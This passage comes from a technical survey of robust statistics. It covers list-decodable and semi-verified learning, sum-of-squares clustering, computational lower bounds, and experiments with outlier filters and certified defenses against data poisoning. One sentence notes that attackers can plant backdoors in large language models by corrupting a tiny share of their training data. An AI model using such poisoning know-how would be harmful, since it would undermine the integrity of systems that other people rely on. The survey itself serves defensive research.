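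The adversary can still defeat the penalty by supplying a loss function so steep that the program will stretch the ellipse as far as needed to fit it. After each fit, the algorithm therefore checks whether each data point has enough others like it, by finding the average of at least αn/2 fitted parameters that gives the point the lowest loss. An honest point has about αn others like it, so some average of their parameters gives it nearly as low a loss as its own parameter does. For a point that stretched the ellipse in a direction of its own, even the best average gives a much higher loss.

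The algorithm lowers the points' weights in proportion to these rises in loss and fits again. It stops when the trace is at most 6r²/α, where r is the radius of the region known to contain the answer. While the trace is above this limit, the honest points lose weight at no more than half the rate of the data as a whole, so they keep at least half of their total weight. In the ten-cluster example the limit is 600,000, and the first fit already satisfies it. The decoy clusters therefore keep their weight, which is correct because they look exactly like the honest one.

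After this first pass, the squared error is of order σr/√α, where σ² bounds the honest variance in every direction. With σ = 1, r = 100 and α = 0.1, the error is about 18, ignoring constants, which is consistent with the shortfall of 15 in the example. To reduce the error, the algorithm groups the fitted parameters into clusters, then runs again on each cluster with the origin moved to that cluster and a smaller r. Again ignoring constants, the error falls from 18 to 7.5, then to 4.9, and settles near σ/√α, or about 3.2.

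The grouping has to keep the honest points together even if the adversary has filled the gaps between clusters. The algorithm partitions the points at random many times, and each partition keeps the honest group whole with probability at least 7/8. It then keeps the values on which most runs agree. The pieces have to be somewhat wider than the honest group, which adds a logarithmic factor to the error.

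The final result for means requires only that the honest distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction and that n is at least d/α. The algorithm then returns on the order of 1/α candidates, one of which is within order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. Ignoring constants, this is 5.5σ when α = 0.1 and 23σ when α = 0.01. These errors are large, but they do not grow with the dimension. A simpler method could return fifty random data points, about five of which would be honest when α = 0.1, but in 10,000 dimensions each of those five would typically be about 100σ from the mean.

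The algorithm needs a value for α. Any value below the true one is valid, but a lower value gives a longer list and a larger error. When α is at least 0.51, the list can have a single entry. If a quarter of the data is corrupted, the error is of order σ. The honest data need only have bounded variance, whereas the 2016 algorithms needed stronger assumptions. But the 2016 algorithms are better when little of the data is corrupted, because their error shrinks towards zero as the corrupted fraction does, while this algorithm's error does not.

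### Choosing from the list with trusted data

A list of answers is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right one. Charikar and colleagues therefore introduced semi-verified learning, in which the algorithm also receives a few data points known to be uncorrupted. They had in mind large crowdsourced data sets and unreliable sensors, where it is too expensive to check everything but feasible to check a few items carefully.

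In 10,000 dimensions, a trusted point typically lies about 100 standard deviations from the true mean, so it is a poor estimate on its own. But comparing two candidates depends only on the point's position along the line between them, where it is typically off by about one standard deviation. Suppose two candidates are 20 standard deviations apart and the better one is 5 from the true mean. A trusted point would have to be off by at least 5 standard deviations along the line to be closer to the worse candidate.

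If the candidates are closer together, the algorithm can average several trusted points. The chance of choosing any given wrong candidate over the right one falls exponentially as trusted points are added, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as Charikar and colleagues state informally. For a list of ten, a handful of trusted points should be enough. Without the untrusted data, estimating the mean to within 5.5 standard deviations in 10,000 dimensions would take about 330 trusted points.

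The reduction also works in reverse. If k trusted points are enough to solve a problem, an algorithm with no trusted data can draw k points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as trusted. All k are honest with probability αᵏ, so about (1/α)ᵏ attempts should include one where every point is honest. For α = 0.1 and k = 3, this produces a list of about 1,000 answers.

The results are weaker when the loss functions aren't strongly convex, that is, when they don't curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The squared distance from a data point is strongly convex, so each point's loss is smallest at one value of the mean. In a classification problem, however, many different classifiers can fit a single labelled example. Without strong convexity, the algorithm can't sharpen its answer by clustering the parameters and running again. It can still find a small ellipse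 that contains a good parameter, and for some losses one trusted point is enough to choose a good parameter from that ellipse.

For linear classification, Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is "essentially vacuous". Under the bound, the average loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times 1/√α, which is about 3.2 when α = 0.1. They use a logarithmic loss, which is never negative and equals log 2, or about 0.69, for a classifier that gives both labels equal probability. A classifier can therefore satisfy the bound while ignoring the data.

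A learner can do much better if the adversary corrupts only the labels and several people label each item. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) studies this case and lets the learner consult an always-correct expert a few times. In a simplified version, 20 of 100 workers are honest and never wrong. If fewer than 20 workers disagree with the majority, at least one honest worker agrees with it, so the majority is right. If 20 or more disagree, the learner asks the expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong. That removes at least 20 people, because either the dissenters or the larger majority were wrong. Only 80 workers are dishonest, so the learner consults the expert at most four times.

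Zeng and Shen also allow honest workers to make mistakes, but only at a rate below α/16, or 1.25% in this example. The number of expert answers needed then depends on α but not on the size of the learning problem.

In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider n yes-or-no questions, of which each person answers r chosen at random. If the honest people make no mistakes, their share only has to exceed 1/2ʳ, which is 1/1,024 when each person answers ten questions. Any set of ten questions has 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If more than 1/1,024 of the people answering that set are honest, more than 1/1,024 of them give the correct pattern. Some other pattern must then come from fewer than 1/1,024 of them, so the learner can rule it out. Ruling out a pattern for every set of ten restricts the possible answers to all n questions so much that trusted answers to a fixed number of random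 questions determine nearly all the rest.

The method needs more than nʳ people, where n is the number of questions and r is the number each person answers. With 1,000 questions and ten answers per person, nʳ is 10³⁰. With two answers per person it is a million, but more than a quarter of the people then have to be honest. Meister and Valiant suggest using the method to recover one group's preferences from a mixed survey, treating everyone outside the group as an adversary. For example, a company could ask a few students about a random selection of products, then infer what students think of the rest from an old survey that didn't record who was a student.

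### Mixture models

The survey example treats one population as honest and all the others as adversarial. The same approach applies to mixture models, a standard statistical tool in which each data point comes from one of k distributions and nobody knows which. The task is to estimate the distributions or group the points by origin. The nine decoy clusters in the earlier example could also be nine real subpopulations.

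Any component of a mixture that makes up at least a share α of the data can be treated as the honest data, so a list-decodable learning algorithm's list contains an accurate answer for each such component. Charikar and colleagues use this to sort nearly all the points correctly when the component means are at least order σ/√α apart, up to logarithmic factors. If the k components are equally large, this is σ√k. The best fast algorithms for general mixtures with bounded variance already needed that much separation, even with few or no corrupted points.

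Treating the other components as an adversary weakens the results surprisingly little, given that it discards everything known about them. Charikar and colleagues suggest that a structure may become hard to find quickly in random data at about the point where an adversary could hide it. Their result for networks fits this less well. It concerns finding k equal-sized communities whose members link to one another more often than to outsiders. Their method needs an average of order k³ log k links per member, while the best fast method for uncorrupted networks needs about k². For ten communities, that is about 2,300 links against 100, before constants.

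The adversary can also place a fake cluster beside a real one, which forces any method to either merge the two or risk splitting the real one. The guarantee therefore allows one component to be split among several groups.

### Higher moments and the sum-of-squares method

The error of order 1/√α is essentially the best possible if the honest data are only known to have bounded variance. For Gaussian data, the best possible error with a short list is of order √log(1/α), which is about 2 instead of 10 when α = 0.01. Algorithms that use only variances cannot achieve this smaller error. For example, suppose the honest 1% of the data has variance 1 and is centred at 10 along some direction, and the adversary puts all the other points at zero. The variance of the whole data set along this direction is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 1.00, the same as if all the data were honest. The corruption is visible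 only in higher moments, such as the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, which is about 100 here and 3 for a Gaussian with variance 1.

In November 2017, three groups posted papers that used higher moments. One of these, *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017), generalised the filter. The original filter can use the median to judge which points lie too far out, but when most points are corrupted, the median may lie in a cluster of them. The new multifilter splits the data into several overlapping subsets, at least one of which is substantially cleaner than the original data, and the algorithm continues with each subset.

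The multifilter also replaces projections with polynomials of degree t, whose variance depends on moments up to order 2t. A polynomial can have high variance either because of bad points or because the current guess at the mean is wrong. A wrong guess can't raise the variance of a projection, since moving a Gaussian doesn't change its variance in any direction. To handle this, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart break the polynomial into a chain of linear functions and feed sample points into it one variable at a time. If the result suddenly becomes large, they can use that step to split the data.

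Polynomials of degree t give an error of order α^(−1/(2t)), up to logarithmic factors, but the running time is exponential in t. If t is proportional to log(1/α), the error falls to order log^(3/2)(1/α) and the running time becomes quasipolynomial. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Honest data | Source | Order of error | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | Charikar and colleagues | √(log(2/α)/α) | 5.5 | 23 |
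| Gaussian, polynomials of degree 2 | Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | α^(−1/4) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian, degree growing with log(1/α) | Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | log^(3/2)(1/α) | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Gaussian, best possible with a short list | Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | √log(1/α) | 1.5 | 2.1 |

If the error bounds are taken at face value, the slower algorithm in the third row beats degree 2 only when fewer than about one point in 20 million is honest. Its importance is theoretical, because it showed that the error need not grow like any fixed power of 1/α.

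Kothari and Steinhardt (2017), in *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms*, wanted to avoid assuming that the data are Gaussian. They observed that the most general algorithms used only a bound on the variance, while the most accurate relied on exact formulas for Gaussian moments and would fail if the data were slightly non-Gaussian. They looked for a compromise that used bounds on a few higher moments. Such an algorithm has to verify that the average of ⟨xᵢ − μ, v⟩^(2t) over the data is small for every direction v, where ⟨xᵢ − μ, v⟩ is the position of point i along v relative to the mean μ. For t = 1 this is an eigenvalue computation, but for larger t they needed the sum-of-squares method.

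This method searches for proofs that are algebraic identities. For example, take data whose d coordinates are independent coin tosses, scored +1 or −1, and let v be a vector of length 1 with coordinates v₁ to v_d. The average fourth power (the fourth moment) along v is 3 − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴). This is less than 3 by 2(v₁²)² + … + 2(v_d²)², a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction.

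Searching for identities of this kind takes time (nd)^O(t) for moments up to 2t. Kothari and Steinhardt proved that short proofs exist, with bounds that do not depend on the dimension, for large samples from any distribution that satisfies the Poincaré inequality. Under this inequality, the variance of any smooth function of the data is at most a constant times its average squared slope. Gaussians satisfy it, as do many distributions with no simple formula for their moments.

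The method could quickly cluster mixtures whose means were separated by order k^γ, for any γ above zero, though it took longer as γ shrank. The best earlier fast algorithm for spherical Gaussians, from 2002, needed separation of order k^(1/4). For k = 10,000 components, √k is 100 and k^(1/4) is 10, while the theoretical minimum for spherical Gaussians, of order √log k, is about 3. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart independently reached k^γ for spherical Gaussians by assigning each data point to the nearest candidate on their list.

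Kothari and Steinhardt's guarantee of exactly k accurate means holds as long as there are at most an eighth as many outliers as points in the smallest cluster. Outliers as numerous as the smallest cluster could form a convincing cluster of their own, and the algorithm would have to return a longer list. Kothari and Steinhardt developed the approach further with David Steurer in a paper published at STOC in 2018. Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li also applied the method to mixtures and robust estimation in the third paper from November 2017, *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*.

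Later work covered more problems and tried to reduce running times. *Robustly Learning any Clusterable Mixture of Gaussians* (2020) drops the requirement that the components be spherical. *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) is an attempt to lower the degree of the proofs, which largely determines the running time. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) speeds up the reduction from mixtures to lists, so that the running time is almost proportional to the size of the data.

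In list-decodable regression, a minority of the points follow one linear relationship, and the algorithm must return a short list of coefficient vectors that includes an accurate one. The clustering step that Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant used for means doesn't work here. With d unknown coefficients, infinitely many relationships fit any single point perfectly, so the squared error on one point is flat in d − 1 directions. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari published a sum-of-squares algorithm for the problem in 2019, and Raghavendra and Yau published another in 2020.

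### Longer lists and smaller errors

None of these algorithms could guarantee an accurate answer for Gaussian data with an honest minority. Even ignoring constant factors, an error of √log(1/α) exceeds one standard deviation once α is below about 0.37, and it grows as α falls. No list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can do better. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) asked in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* whether a longer list could reduce the error to any chosen ε (here ε is the error, not the corruption fraction). Two of the paper's four authors, Daniel Kane and Jerry Li, had worked on the 2016 filter.

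Earlier proofs relied on finding a group of points that overlaps the honest group. This approach can't give high accuracy, because the overlap might consist entirely of extreme points. The top tenth of a bell curve, for example, averages 1.75 standard deviations from the centre. Chen and colleagues instead count how many different means are compatible with the data. A candidate mean is compatible if the data are at least as dense everywhere as a Gaussian centred on it and scaled down by α.

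If the candidates are far apart, at least half of each one's Gaussian mass lies in the region closer to that candidate than to any other. Each region then contains at least α/2 of the data, so there are at most 2/α candidates. This argument fails if the candidates are only ε apart, because their Gaussians overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues use an isoperimetric inequality, which gives a lower bound on how much a region's Gaussian mass grows when the region expands by a given distance. In a representative case with L candidates, the inequality implies that each region holds at least exp(cε√log L)/L of its own candidate's Gaussian mass, for some constant c. The L regions together then hold at least α exp(cε√log L) of the data. This fraction can't exceed 1, so log L is at most of order log²(1/α)/ε².

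The list length is therefore exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)), regardless of the dimension, and Chen and colleagues proved that no method can improve anything but the constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and α = 0.1, an error of 1 requires a list of about 200 entries, and an error of 0.5 requires more than a billion. For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, values the paper uses to motivate the problem, the list would have more than 10^8,000 entries.

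Their algorithm finds a low-dimensional subspace that contains essentially all the compatible means, then searches within it. It does not use the sum-of-squares method. For fixed α and ε, the running time is polynomial in the dimension, but the exponent is of order log L, which is about 19,000 in the last example. The result applies only to Gaussians with uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1.

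The practical gain is greater for semi-verified learning, because the number of trusted points needed grows with the logarithm of the list length L. With a short list, the chosen candidate could still be more than a standard deviation off, however many trusted points are used to choose it. With the longer list, on the order of log(L)/ε² trusted points are enough to find an answer within ε of the truth. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this is about 85 points, ignoring constant factors. In 10,000 dimensions, averaging trusted points alone would require about 40,000 of them for the same accuracy.

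This advantage disappears if the required error is small enough. A learner using only trusted data needs about d/ε² points to reach an error of ε, so by these bounds the untrusted data reduce the number of trusted points needed only when d exceeds about log²(1/α)/ε². With α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, that threshold is about 19,000 dimensions.

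## Proofs of limits: what no estimator, or no fast one, can do

Many of the error rates in the last two sections came with a claim that nothing better is possible. Some of these claims are statistical and hold for every estimator, however slow, because the corrupted data don't contain enough information. Others are computational, meaning that an accurate estimator exists but apparently no fast one does. The basic statistical limits have short, complete proofs, but the computational limits rest on partial evidence, one popular form of which has looked weaker since 2025.

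### Errors that more data cannot remove

Suppose the honest data come from a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the sample is unlimited, and the adversary adds 10% of the points. The Gaussian has one of two possible centres, a distance δ apart. Taking the higher of the two bell curves at each value on the line and multiplying it by 0.9 gives a new curve. If the area under this curve is exactly 1, it describes a possible data set, and the adversary can produce it from either Gaussian by adding points wherever the other bell curve is higher. The statistician then sees the same data whichever centre is the true one.

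The area under the higher of the two curves is 1 plus their total variation distance, so that distance must be 1/9. For these Gaussians the distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, which equals 1/9 when δ is about 0.28. Any estimate is therefore at least 0.14 from one of the two possible centres. The median's worst error is also 0.14, so no estimator does better than the median in one dimension.

The same argument works for other distributions. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains that nobody can tell two distributions apart under additive contamination if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). The argument also works in any dimension, since two Gaussians with different centres differ only along the line joining those centres. The best possible error for a Gaussian mean is of the order of √(d/n) or ε, whichever is larger. With d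 = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these terms are equal at a million data points, and collecting more data improves the error by at most a constant factor.

An adversary who can replace points does more damage. Two Gaussians whose centres are 0.51 apart have a total variation distance of 0.2, so an equal mixture of them is within 0.1 of each. The adversary can therefore turn either one into the mixture by replacing a tenth of the data. The corrupted data then look the same in both cases, so an error of 0.25 is unavoidable. The median again achieves this error.

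The unavoidable error is larger when less is known about the honest data. If only a bound on the variance is known, the error is of order √ε, since the honest data may themselves include outliers on one side. For distributions with tails as thin as a Gaussian's but no other known shape, Diakonikolas and Kane give a limit of ε√log(1/ε), because a bell curve missing its highest tenth of values could be either an adversary's work or the honest distribution.

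The filter's error of ε√log(1/ε) is therefore the best possible for distributions with thin tails. Slow methods such as the Tukey median can do better, with error of order ε, only when the uncorrupted data are known to be exactly Gaussian.

When most of the data are corrupt, the corresponding limit is √log(1/α). Chen and colleagues note that this is unavoidable for any list whose length is polynomial in 1/α. Suppose α = 0.01, d = 10,000, and half of all the data follow a Gaussian centred at zero. The honest data could be centred at any of 20,000 points, one unit from zero along each axis in either direction. A Gaussian centred at one of these points, scaled down to 1% of the data, fits under the central Gaussian except in the tail more than 3.4 standard deviations beyond its own centre. That tail holds about 0.03% of the smaller Gaussian's mass, so the adversary can fill in the missing points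 for all 20,000 candidates with about 6% of the data.

Any of the 20,000 could then be the true centre. They lie at least √2 apart, so a list that guarantees an error below 0.7 needs at least 20,000 entries, although 1/α is only 100.

Corruption can also raise the amount of data needed. With clean data, deciding whether a d-dimensional Gaussian's mean is zero or at least some fixed distance away takes a number of samples proportional to √d. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that the number becomes proportional to d if an adversary can add a small constant fraction of points. For d = 10,000, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100, ignoring constant factors. Estimating the mean, by contrast, takes about as many samples with corruption as without it, if running time doesn't matter.

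### Statistical query algorithms

The same paper addresses the gap between ε and ε√log(1/ε) for statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function of a single data point and receives the function's average over the data distribution, to within a tolerance τ, but never sees individual data points. Answering one query from real data takes about 1/τ² samples.

The restriction still allows the filter, which can run entirely on such queries because covariances and the share of points beyond a threshold are both averages. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, so could every other algorithm then known to have a non-trivial guarantee for the problems they studied. Lower bounds for this class also don't depend on any unproven conjecture.

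Their proof hides information in a single direction, v. The data follow a standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v. Along v they follow another distribution, A, whose first m moments match those of a standard Gaussian. High-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and any of them could be v. Along a direction nearly perpendicular to v, the data look almost perfectly Gaussian, because projection blurs every feature of A except its low-order moments, which match the Gaussian's. A query about one direction therefore rules out very few candidates. Averages of products of m + 1 coordinates would reveal v, but in d dimensions there are about d^(m + 1) of them, or 10^16 when d = 10,000 and m = 3.

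Applying this to robust estimation requires A to be a slightly corrupted Gaussian with the wrong centre. Deletion makes this possible, as in the earlier example of an adversary who shifts the mean by 0.39 without changing the variance. For small ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues matched more moments by corrupting a fraction ε of a Gaussian centred 100ε from zero, so that its early moments equal those of a Gaussian centred at zero. The number of moments they could match grows like log^(1/4)(1/ε).

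A statistical query algorithm that reaches an error of order ε therefore needs time of about d to the power log^(1/4)(1/ε), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the time is not polynomial in d and 1/ε. A more general version of the bound shows that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can substantially improve on the order of the filter's error. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found a slower algorithm that reaches order ε, with √log(1/ε) in the exponent, so their lower bound is roughly tight.

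For a Gaussian mean, fast methods lose little accuracy. Ignoring constants, their error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is only 3.7 even when one point in a million is corrupt. In other problems, the known fast methods need many more samples than slow ones. Estimating a Gaussian's variance in every direction to within a constant factor takes on the order of d samples if time is unlimited. The known fast robust methods need about d², and the lower bound suggests that fast methods cannot do much better. With d = 10,000, this is 100 million samples instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants. There is a similar quadratic gap for means with only k nonzero coordinates.

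The limit for Gaussian means disappears under additive contamination, where the adversary can add points but not delete them. Diakonikolas and colleagues point to concurrent work that reaches an error of order ε in polynomial time in this setting. Roughly, this is because bad points that shift the mean also raise the variance, and without deletion the adversary can do little to lower it again. With ε = 0.1, an adversary that must keep the variance at 1 can shift the mean by at most about 0.105, compared with 0.39 when it can also delete points.

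None of this proves that every fast algorithm must fail. A statistical query algorithm cannot compare particular data points or solve equations that link them, and some problems can be solved quickly only by such methods. An unconditional proof that no polynomial-time algorithm reaches error of order ε would be extraordinarily difficult, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could find the Tukey median in polynomial time and so reach that error.

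### Low-degree evidence

Theorists have another way to predict which problems are hard. They compare a "null" distribution Q, which is pure noise, with a "planted" distribution P, which contains a hidden structure. They then ask how well a polynomial f in the data can separate the two. The low-degree advantage is the largest value of

(E_P f − E_Q f) / √Var_Q f

over all polynomials f up to a chosen degree. The numerator is the difference between the average values of f under P and Q, and the denominator is how much f fluctuates under pure noise. If the ratio stays bounded as the problem grows, no polynomial of that degree separates the two distributions reliably by this measure. Theorists usually treat failure at degrees somewhat above log n, where n is the size of the problem, as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm will succeed.

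Some fast algorithms succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. For example, low-degree polynomials cannot tell whether random linear equations over the integers modulo 2 have a common solution, but Gaussian elimination can. Gaussian elimination breaks down when noise corrupts a tiny share of the equations, so in his 2018 doctoral thesis Samuel Hopkins restricted his low-degree conjecture to algorithms that tolerate noise. He also required the null distribution to have independent entries and the planted one to be unchanged by relabelling, so that an algorithm could not exploit a few special rows.

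Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found a counterexample that meets all these conditions. They hid the values of a secret polynomial in a random-looking graph with n vertices. A polynomial of degree 100 over a finite field, for example, can take any values at 101 points, so small groups of its values look completely random, but the first 101 determine the rest. The low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n, which would suggest a running time almost exponential in n. But a decoder for error-correcting codes detects the hidden structure in time n^O(log n), even with noise.

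That is still slower than polynomial time, so it left open the form of the conjecture that theorists rely on most. A year later, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted that form with a related construction. Any group of up to about (log n)² edges in Mao's graphs looks like fair coin tosses, and variants of the construction extend this to any higher power of log n. A test that multiplies certain entries together and computes the rank of the resulting matrix detects the structure in time proportional to n², again with a small constant rate of noise.

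Both constructions rely on algebraic codes, which rarely arise by chance in statistical data. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an example from robust statistics where the method fails. In one version, a small share α of the points lies exactly at zero, while the null distribution has no such cluster. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, about 920 points would include nine at zero, which a simple search can find. Low-degree polynomials fail to detect them, even at degrees that grow like a power of d. The search also works if every point is slightly perturbed, so it doesn't depend on points coinciding exactly.

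Jia and Vijayaraghavan's example falls outside Hopkins's original conditions because its null distribution does not have independent coordinates, but researchers had routinely applied the method to such problems. Jia and Vijayaraghavan contrast it with problems like that of Diakonikolas and colleagues, where the data are non-Gaussian along a single hidden direction, which theorists still believe are hard. None of the counterexamples gives a faster algorithm for estimating a Gaussian mean. Buhai and colleagues accept that a vanishing advantage may still count as evidence of hardness. But these results make it harder to treat a vanishing advantage as sufficient evidence, particularly for a problem nobody has attacked by other means.

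### What the adversary knows

Under strong contamination, the adversary can delete points and can inspect the sample before choosing what to corrupt. The computational gap for Gaussian means comes from deletion. In the hard examples of Diakonikolas and colleagues, the adversary alters the distribution before sampling, so it cannot use knowledge of the sample.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, studied how much an adversary gains by seeing the sample. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious one must choose a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. Suppose an algorithm needs n points and withstands an oblivious adversary. To defend it against an adaptive one, Blanc and Valiant collect a much larger sample of m points and run the algorithm on n of them, chosen at random. The adaptive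 adversary can tailor the corruption to the full sample but doesn't know which points the algorithm will use.

The defence works for every type of corruption Blanc and Valiant consider, and a polynomial-time algorithm still runs in polynomial time, but the guarantee requires an enormous sample. The sample size m must be of order n⁴(ln k)²/η⁴, where k is the number of ways the adversary can alter one point and η is the permitted change in the probability of success. If the adversary can only delete points, k is 2, and with n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, m is about 5 × 10^15, ignoring constant factors. Blanc and Valiant still recommend trying subsampling in practice, where a much smaller sample may be enough.

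Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the size of a population of about a million by drawing members at random and counting repeats. Among 10,000 draws, about 50 pairs will match. An adaptive adversary can remove every match by deleting half a percent of the draws, which makes the population look far larger. An oblivious adversary can't do this because it doesn't know which members will come up twice. Blanc and Valiant proved that, up to logarithmic factors, an adaptive adversary raises the number of samples needed from the square root of the population size to the population size itself.

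The equivalence can also fail completely when k is infinite. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) shows that any class of distributions that is learnable from clean data remains learnable under additive contamination, with a constant-factor loss of accuracy. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that some learnable classes do not remain learnable if the adversary sees the sample before contaminating it. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which keeps k finite, and because m depends only on the logarithm of k, high precision increases m relatively little. So in most practical settings, keeping a data set secret from an attacker protects it less than one might expect.

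### What every guarantee assumes

All the positive results assume a limit on how much of the data the adversary controls. The filter needs an upper bound on ε, and list-decodable learning needs a lower bound on α. If an attacker controls more than the assumed share, the guarantee no longer applies, and the user may not be able to tell this from the output.

The honest data must also be regular in some known way, even when the adversary controls very little. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which each possible distribution takes its mean as a value with probability ε, and every other value occurs at most once in the data. With clean data, a statistician can find the mean by waiting for a value to appear twice. An adversary who can replace an ε fraction of the points can remove every copy of that value, and with it all information about the mean. Charikar and colleagues assume nothing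 about the corrupted majority, but they still require the honest points to have bounded variance.

No one can confirm these assumptions from the data alone, because the honest points aren't labeled. An algorithm can check that most points have low variance, but not that those points are the honest ones. If a tenth of a hospital's patients have unusual measurements, a filter set to tolerate 10% corruption may discard them as if their records were fabricated. Justifying ε therefore requires outside knowledge, such as how many contributors an attacker could plausibly control.

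## Experiments: robust estimators and poisoned training data

To test a robust method, researchers usually corrupt clean data themselves, so that they know the corruption fraction and the right answer. From 2017 they tested the new algorithms this way, first on estimating means and covariances, then on spam filters and image classifiers, mostly with good results. Large language models are a different problem, because an attacker can plant a backdoor in one by corrupting a fraction of the training data so small that it would barely change an average.

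### The filter in practice

When Diakonikolas and colleagues implemented the original filter as written, it removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too cautious. For their 2017 paper, they centred the data on the median along the direction of greatest variance, since bad points may already have shifted the mean. They also added a heuristic that adjusts the cut-off until the filter discards between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the data.

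The mean estimation experiments used 100 to 400 dimensions and up to 400,000 points, of which a fraction ε = 0.1 were bad. The honest points followed a Gaussian with a mean of 1 in every coordinate. Half of the bad points had coordinates of 0 or 1 chosen at random, and the other half had zeros in all but two coordinates. None of the bad points lay much further from the true mean than a typical honest point, yet in 400 dimensions they shifted the sample mean by about 1.5, compared with an error of about 0.03 from the honest points alone.

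The competing methods included the sample mean, the geometric median, removing distant points, and RANSAC, an older method that computes an estimate from each of many random subsamples and keeps the one that fits best. The errors of all four grew with the dimension. The algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala did much better, and the filter did better still, with almost the same error as an estimate from only the uncorrupted points.

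The filter's advantage was larger for covariance estimation, tested with ε = 0.05 and up to 100 dimensions. In the higher dimensions, its error exceeded the unavoidable sampling error by about 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm. In one version of this test, every bad point was exactly at the centre, so a search for distant points would not have found any of them.

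In these tests, the researchers used only a few fixed kinds of bad points and deleted no honest ones, but they looked for the kinds that gave the competing methods the most trouble. The theorems cover every other adversary, but only up to unspecified constants. The experiments provide evidence that those constants are often small.

The same researchers also ran a test on real data, from a well-known genetic study of 1,387 Europeans. Plotting each person along the two directions of greatest genetic variation produces something close to a map of Europe. The researchers added artificial points to a 20-dimensional version of the data, which wrecked the map. Removing distant points did not restore it. The filter mostly restored it, and Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm was the only alternative that also gave a meaningful picture. Judging the maps is partly subjective, because there is no correct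 covariance to compare them with.

The filter also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data set included only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that any robust algorithm could reasonably treat four such points as outliers in a mostly Western European sample. Whether removing them is a success or a failure depends on what the analyst wanted to know.

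### Bounds that cover every attack on a given data set

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a cleverer one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang tried to calculate the most damage any attack could do to a particular data set. Their attacker knows the defence and all n clean data points, and adds εn poisoned ones. The defender discards points outside a permitted region and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

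The calculation relies on a simple bound. For any fixed classifier, the attacker can do no better than to put every poisoned point at the permitted location where the classifier's loss is greatest. The total loss is then at most

(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (greatest loss at any permitted point).

Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 at any permitted point. With ε = 0.3, its total loss on the combined data is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The defender picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so that classifier's total is at most 0.09 too. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data is also at most 0.09.

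An algorithm searches for the classifier that minimizes this bound. At each step it finds the most damaging permitted point for the current classifier, then adjusts the classifier. Together, these points form an actual attack. If the attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is close to the worst damage an attacker could actually do.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knew the true centre of each class. The defender discarded points too far from their class's centre, either in straight-line distance or along the line joining the two centres. The researchers tested this defence on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images, and dogs from fish, with 1,800. Even with ε = 0.3, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either task. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals.

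Text was much easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned film reviews to the training data raised a sentiment classifier's test error from 12% to 23%. The 25,000 reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the high dimension, which gives an attacker many ways to build a harmful review that still lies in the permitted region.

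A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. When the defence used these estimates and ε was 0.3, an attack raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40% and the error on the animals from 1% to 22%. The poisoned points pulled the estimated centres towards them until they fell inside the permitted region. The defence still protected the digits when ε was at most 0.05. These results are a practical reason to estimate the centres robustly, which is the problem the filter addresses, but the experiments covered only the two simple distance rules.

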